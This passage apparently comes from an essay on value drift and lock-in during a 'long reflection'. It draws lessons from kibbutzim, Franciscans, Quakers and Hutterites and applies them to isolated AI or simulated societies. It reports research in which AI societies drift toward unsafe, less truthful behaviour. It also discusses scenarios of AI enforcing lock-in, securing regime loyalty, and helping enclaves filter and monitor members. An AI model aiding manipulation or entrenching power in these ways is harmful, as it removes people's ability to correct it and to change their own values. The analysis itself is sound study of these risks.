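| Succession | Rarer, but bad leaders stay | Fewer fights over income | Little effect | Leaders can copy themselves |
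| Interpretation | Founders can answer questions | Less pressure to relax rules | Disputes continue | Designers can consult saved founders |
| Polarization | More meetings among the same people | Little effect | Old objections survive | Copies bring no new arguments |
| Loss of outside correction | Fewer newcomers | Less need for outsiders | Old texts can correct some errors | Depends on who is watching |

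### Leaving, copying and succession

Educated members left the kibbutzim partly because they could earn more in the city. If nobody needed to earn a living, that motive would disappear. But leaving over a disagreement would become easier, since people who moved out would not lose their home or their security. Those who left would then differ from those who stayed mainly in their beliefs, so departures could change the group's values faster than they did in the kibbutz. Designers of a simulation could forbid anyone to leave, but then the doubters would stay, and outsiders could no longer judge the community by how many people wanted to leave.

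Copying from one generation to the next would cause much less drift if nobody died, because elders would still be there to explain their principles. But adults would still copy one another, so a small community could lose much of its diversity by chance within decades.

Exact digital copies would prevent random errors but preserve any mistake in the original. For example, the simulated population in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* started with a distorted mix of values, which exact copying would have preserved.

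Immortal founders would spare a community the kind of disputes that followed Francis's death. But living founders can cause disputes too. Cabet tried to rewrite the Icarians' constitution, and they had to expel him. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on how long values stay entrenched. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

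### Rules, discussion and outside correction

Perfect records would not have prevented the Franciscans' quarrels, because friars on both sides could already read what Francis had written. If he had lived on, they could have asked him whether poverty or obedience mattered more. But after three centuries he might have changed his mind, and friars who had vowed to keep the Rule of 1223 might have trusted its text over him. Ample resources could have helped more, because the popes relaxed the Rule partly so that the order could house and train its members.

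Records could bring old objections back into a one-sided discussion if somebody reads them. A simulation that uses copies of one member would start with fewer arguments than a group of different members. In the earlier dress code example, forty different members would together know nearly all twenty arguments, while forty copies of one member would know only four and would have to think of the rest themselves.

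The loss of outside correction is the hardest to fix, because the shelter exists largely to keep outsiders away. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AIs that keeps improving itself in complete isolation cannot keep the safe behavior it started with. When AIs train only on one another's output, human standards can affect each new version only through the version before it. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the new version can then contain no more information about those standards than the old one did.

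The theorem allows the amount to stay the same, so Wang and colleagues need a further assumption to predict a decline. They assume that safe behaviors that have become rare will drop out of the training samples, and that the AIs will then gradually lose them. In their experiments, small models did become less truthful and easier to trick into harmful answers over 20 rounds.

The theorem also allows isolated thinking to be useful. A mathematician locked in a room with a set of axioms receives no new information, but can still prove things that nobody knew. Sheltered deliberators could likewise work out what their values imply, but they could not recover a fact about their founders or the outside world that they had all forgotten and nobody had written down.

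### Dai and Christiano on competition

Wei Dai suspects that much of this correction has come from competition. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he described two ways in which habits of reasoning could get worse without anyone intending it. People hold beliefs, like they wear clothes, partly to show what kind of person they are, so beliefs can change with fashion. New technology can also disrupt old habits, as he thought cable news and social media had recently done. He could not see what would counteract such drift if there were no competition. He also asked what would happen to discussion if AIs competed on people's behalf, since people now argue largely to win status, allies and mates.

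Christiano thought the disagreement was about degree. If only a few people go wrong, it is good that competition weeds them out, but if nearly everyone does, progress depends on splitting into groups repeatedly and letting the worse ones fail. He expected to lose 10% of the future's potential value to easy failures and another 10% to hard ones. He guessed that competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, which would save about 5% in total. Dai, who expected bad deliberation to reduce that value by more than 50%, asked why Christiano seemed so sure that almost everyone who falls for a bad idea will eventually "snap out of" it.

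We can test some of this against history. Communities sometimes recovered their founding values, but slowly and rarely without outside help. The Quakers took about a century to ban slaveholding, with encouragement from London. The Transylvanian Hutterites went about 65 years without common property until outsiders revived it. Christiano remarked that threats of violence play an essential role in many scenarios with a lot of backsliding. That fits the Hutterites in Hungary, whose books the Jesuits burned and whom they tortured, and who never recovered their founding values. But many of Japan's hidden Christians refused to rejoin the Church after the government lifted its ban on Christianity, so a change that begins under threat can outlast the threat.

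The changes were also less random than changes in fashion. Most kibbutzim moved toward market wages, and opinions changed most where the debt crisis was worst. The Hutterites twice gave up common property for private farming, as practiced by most of their neighbors. A steady pull toward what most people find natural is not much more reassuring than random drift, since it could take every group in the same wrong direction.

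Better judgment did not always depend on competition, either. Philadelphia's Quakers banned slaveholding after giving up political power, and the ban gave them no obvious advantage over their neighbors.

Every one of these communities had to support itself, so none can show what would happen without competition. We also cannot use them to estimate what share of potential value bad deliberation would destroy. Their relevance depends partly on how long the deliberation lasts. Christiano had in mind ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and was unsure that people would get even that. MacAskill once suggested that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on the long reflection, which is 400 generations at 25 years each. Evidence about founders' great-grandchildren is mainly relevant to the longer plan.

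### Thinking without contact with reality

A critic of the long reflection uses a worry like Dai's to argue against pausing growth. In war, trade and engineering, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. A tribe that becomes too self-destructive can no longer hunt, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. During a long reflection, with no wars, no settlement of space and perhaps little growth, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe, make believers look good or stigmatize people who disagree. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and moral argument would become a way to claim a larger share. The critic adds that Japan shut out most of the world under the Tokugawa shoguns but, as far as the critic knows, did not use its seclusion to make any great advance.

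One could object that people don't learn what is right by winning a war. The critic answers that practical problems train people in habits moral philosophy also needs, such as following a chain of logic. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from practical problems. Kibbutz members seem to have blamed equal sharing for their debt crisis, which had more to do with interest rates.

MacAskill would keep one kind of competition, fairly free migration, because people moving to another society is some evidence that it is better. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* raises two difficulties. A society may be pleasant only because others support it, as when it raises few children and relies on immigrants. The most attractive country might also have to close its borders, because MacAskill wants to stop any country from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting its population. The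 paper also criticizes him for wanting a central power that could stop change for a while and limit competition between values.

The critic concedes that the plan does not clearly forbid growth on Earth. A version that allowed building and trading and ruled out only irreversible steps, such as settling space, would avoid much of the objection.

### How the setting changes people

Even a perfectly comfortable place to think could affect what people conclude. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a retreat where one person works out their values with a superintelligent AI adviser and can simulate other lives. Someone who spends years there alone may become lonely and bored. Company would help, but the person might then try to impress the others or sympathize more with the values of people they love. Their conclusions could also depend on the order in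 which they encounter arguments and how the adviser words things. They might also spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget why they came.

Gloor is unsure whether the lack of competition would make reflection purer or detach values from what ordinarily motivates people. He also points out that nothing in the retreat would be urgent. Some people today build their lives around a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. With poverty and factory farming out of sight, working out one's values might feel more like writing a long-planned novel. The Quaker John Woolman's campaign against slavery gives some reason to take this seriously. It grew out of a day when his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for a woman, and members of a sheltered community might never face such a request.

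Before the reflection begins, somebody has to use the values they already have to decide how much company, urgency and advice it should include. Gloor asks why people who trust themselves to make those choices should not also trust some of their present moral convictions.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worries that people in an ideal environment could become badly twisted in ways that nobody can yet predict. A commenter replied that the idealized people could foresee any danger we can foresee today, and could look for others by, for instance, sealing off part of their society and studying it from outside. Armstrong doubted that they would always notice in time, since they might already have altered themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone spots a flaw, but would also create more social pressure. He would therefore try to solve problems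 about values early, while we understand the pressures on us, and leave technical problems to our simulated successors.

The historian Kataoka claimed that Japan's hidden Christians gradually forgot their Buddhism was a disguise. If so, they are a case of the kind Armstrong fears, and by then nobody inside the community could have pointed out the mistake.

### Enclaves that never change

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, worries that some people will refuse to reflect at all. In his scenario, AI doesn't take over, power stays spread out and everyone has enough to live on. But AI-made media and manipulation make the outside world frightening, and other AI tools make it easy to shut out. A pastor asks an AI what contact with AI will do to his congregation. The AI recommends content filters, monitoring and lessons that protect children against doubt. AIs write thousands of gripping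 novels that fit the faith, and teach calculus without ever mentioning evolution. If medicine also keeps people from dying, the elders of 2025 could still be making the rules in 3025.

Existing enclaves need some contact with the outside world. The Twelve Tribes run restaurants, and the Amish hire drivers. People who grow up in these communities often struggle to earn a living outside them, and their parents have to weigh that against the dangers they see in the wider culture. Shlegeris expects AI to handle the unavoidable contact and make the economic sacrifice unnecessary.

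He thinks his more optimistic friends wrongly assume that everyone, given the chance, would follow arguments wherever they lead. He expects that devout Christians would abandon an AI that told them their faith was unfounded. *Reminder*, an online essay, similarly suggests that alignment researchers tend to assume an AI will serve people like themselves, who are unsure of their values and willing to question them. This is a problem for any proposal that relies on the whole population to deliberate, because many people may not want to.

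A sealed enclave would be a small case of lock-in. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once far fewer outcomes for it are likely than before. This covers rulers who could still change course but never will. His essay for Forethought describes several ways lock-in could happen. A government could have an AI enforce its constitution, and keep copies of the original AI to check that later versions still interpret the text the same way. It could design the next generation's preferences so that they have no wish to rebel. Zealots could also alter themselves to become unable to doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could also secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

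No earlier authority had such tools. Even with the threat of excommunication behind it, Nicholas III's ruling on Franciscan poverty lasted only 43 years.

### When ten groups agree

Running the deliberation several times can help catch a mistake. Suppose ten isolated groups each decide whether to share grain equally or by need. One answer is right, and outsiders initially think each is equally likely to be right. Each group normally has a 70% chance of finding the right answer, independently of the others. But there is a 5% chance that all ten share a leaning toward need so strong that each has a 95% chance of choosing it, whether or not it is right. A slight leaning can become that strong over generations, as it did among idealized learners who always adopted the most probable hypothesis.

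| Groups that choose need | Chance that need is right, if no shared leaning is possible | Chance that need is right, with a 5% risk of a shared leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 8 of 10 | 99.4% | 98% |
| 9 of 10 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 99.98% | 65% |

If need is right, ten unbiased groups all choose it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Ten biased groups all choose it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), right or wrong. Unanimity therefore makes a shared leaning much more likely than it was at first. With the 5% risk included, the chance that need is right is

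(0.95 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰) / (0.95 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰) = 65%.

A single group that chose need would have given 68%, so ten in agreement are slightly weaker evidence than one.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased against the suspect, ten witnesses all picking him is weaker evidence of guilt than three doing so. They note that under ancient Jewish law, a defendant in a capital case went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, unanimously found him guilty.

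The remedy is to vary whatever the groups have in common. Suppose five groups come from one design and five from another, and each design has an independent 5% risk of leaning toward need. If all ten groups vote for need, it is then 96% likely to be right. Independent designs may be hard to find, though, because every group would consist of human beings or of language models with similar training.

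If different runs of one person's reflection reached different conclusions, Gloor would suspect that something about the procedure was unreliable. The person's values might also be under-defined, meaning that no single answer is uniquely theirs. In either case, making one run's answer permanent would be unwise.

### Safeguards

Designers of a simulation could save its state and restart from it if something went wrong. Wang and colleagues propose comparing an AI society with its original version at regular intervals and rolling it back if it has moved too far. This would limit drift, but it could also undo endorsed change, because the comparison measures only how far the society has moved. The same rule would have sent Philadelphia's Quakers back to tolerating slavery. It might be better to let the saved founders read the later society's reasons and say which they accept, although Yudkowsky's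 doubts about a Last Judge also apply to them. If simulated people matter morally, erasing the later society could amount to killing its members.

Outside reviewers need enough in common with a group to understand it, but not so much that they share its faults. Cistercian visitors did not stop a change that their own houses were also making, and Engelberg's political patrons installed bad abbots. Groups that deliberate separately could inspect one another, as Benedictine abbeys do. But the inspections would influence the groups, so their later agreement would be weaker evidence for their conclusions, unless each group recorded its conclusions before the visitors arrived. If all of humanity deliberated in one discussion, there would be no outsiders to review it.

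Dissenters are useful if they can speak without losing their place in the community and can bring back a failed proposal, as the Quakers of Chester did. Appointed dissenters would not have the same value. In the example of the ten groups, a vote of nine to one is better evidence than ten to none because groups with a strong shared leaning would rarely disagree. A group ordered to dissent provides no such evidence.

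A deadline would leave less time for small changes to build up, but it could also commit people to whatever they happened to believe when it arrived. Gloor warns that people in a strange environment might fix their values on impulse just to be done with it. By Christiano's rough estimate, each year of delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth, so waiting 10,000 years would reduce it by 0.001%. The wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the loss from bad deliberation by a hundredth of a percentage point, but drift over that time could also make the loss larger.

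Making the results reversible would reduce the damage from any mistake the other safeguards missed. Christiano thought the main danger in easy failures was that people could lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses mathematical models of societies that rely heavily on AI and finds a risk of lock-in when the AI's alignment does not adapt to changing norms.

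A right to change course does little if the people in power can make sure nobody uses it. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure the next twenty, then the forty after that, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each term were twice as long as the last, five terms would keep it in power for 310 years. Regular votes would not prevent this if the government could also design future voters' preferences, so keeping the result reversible would require limits on that power too.
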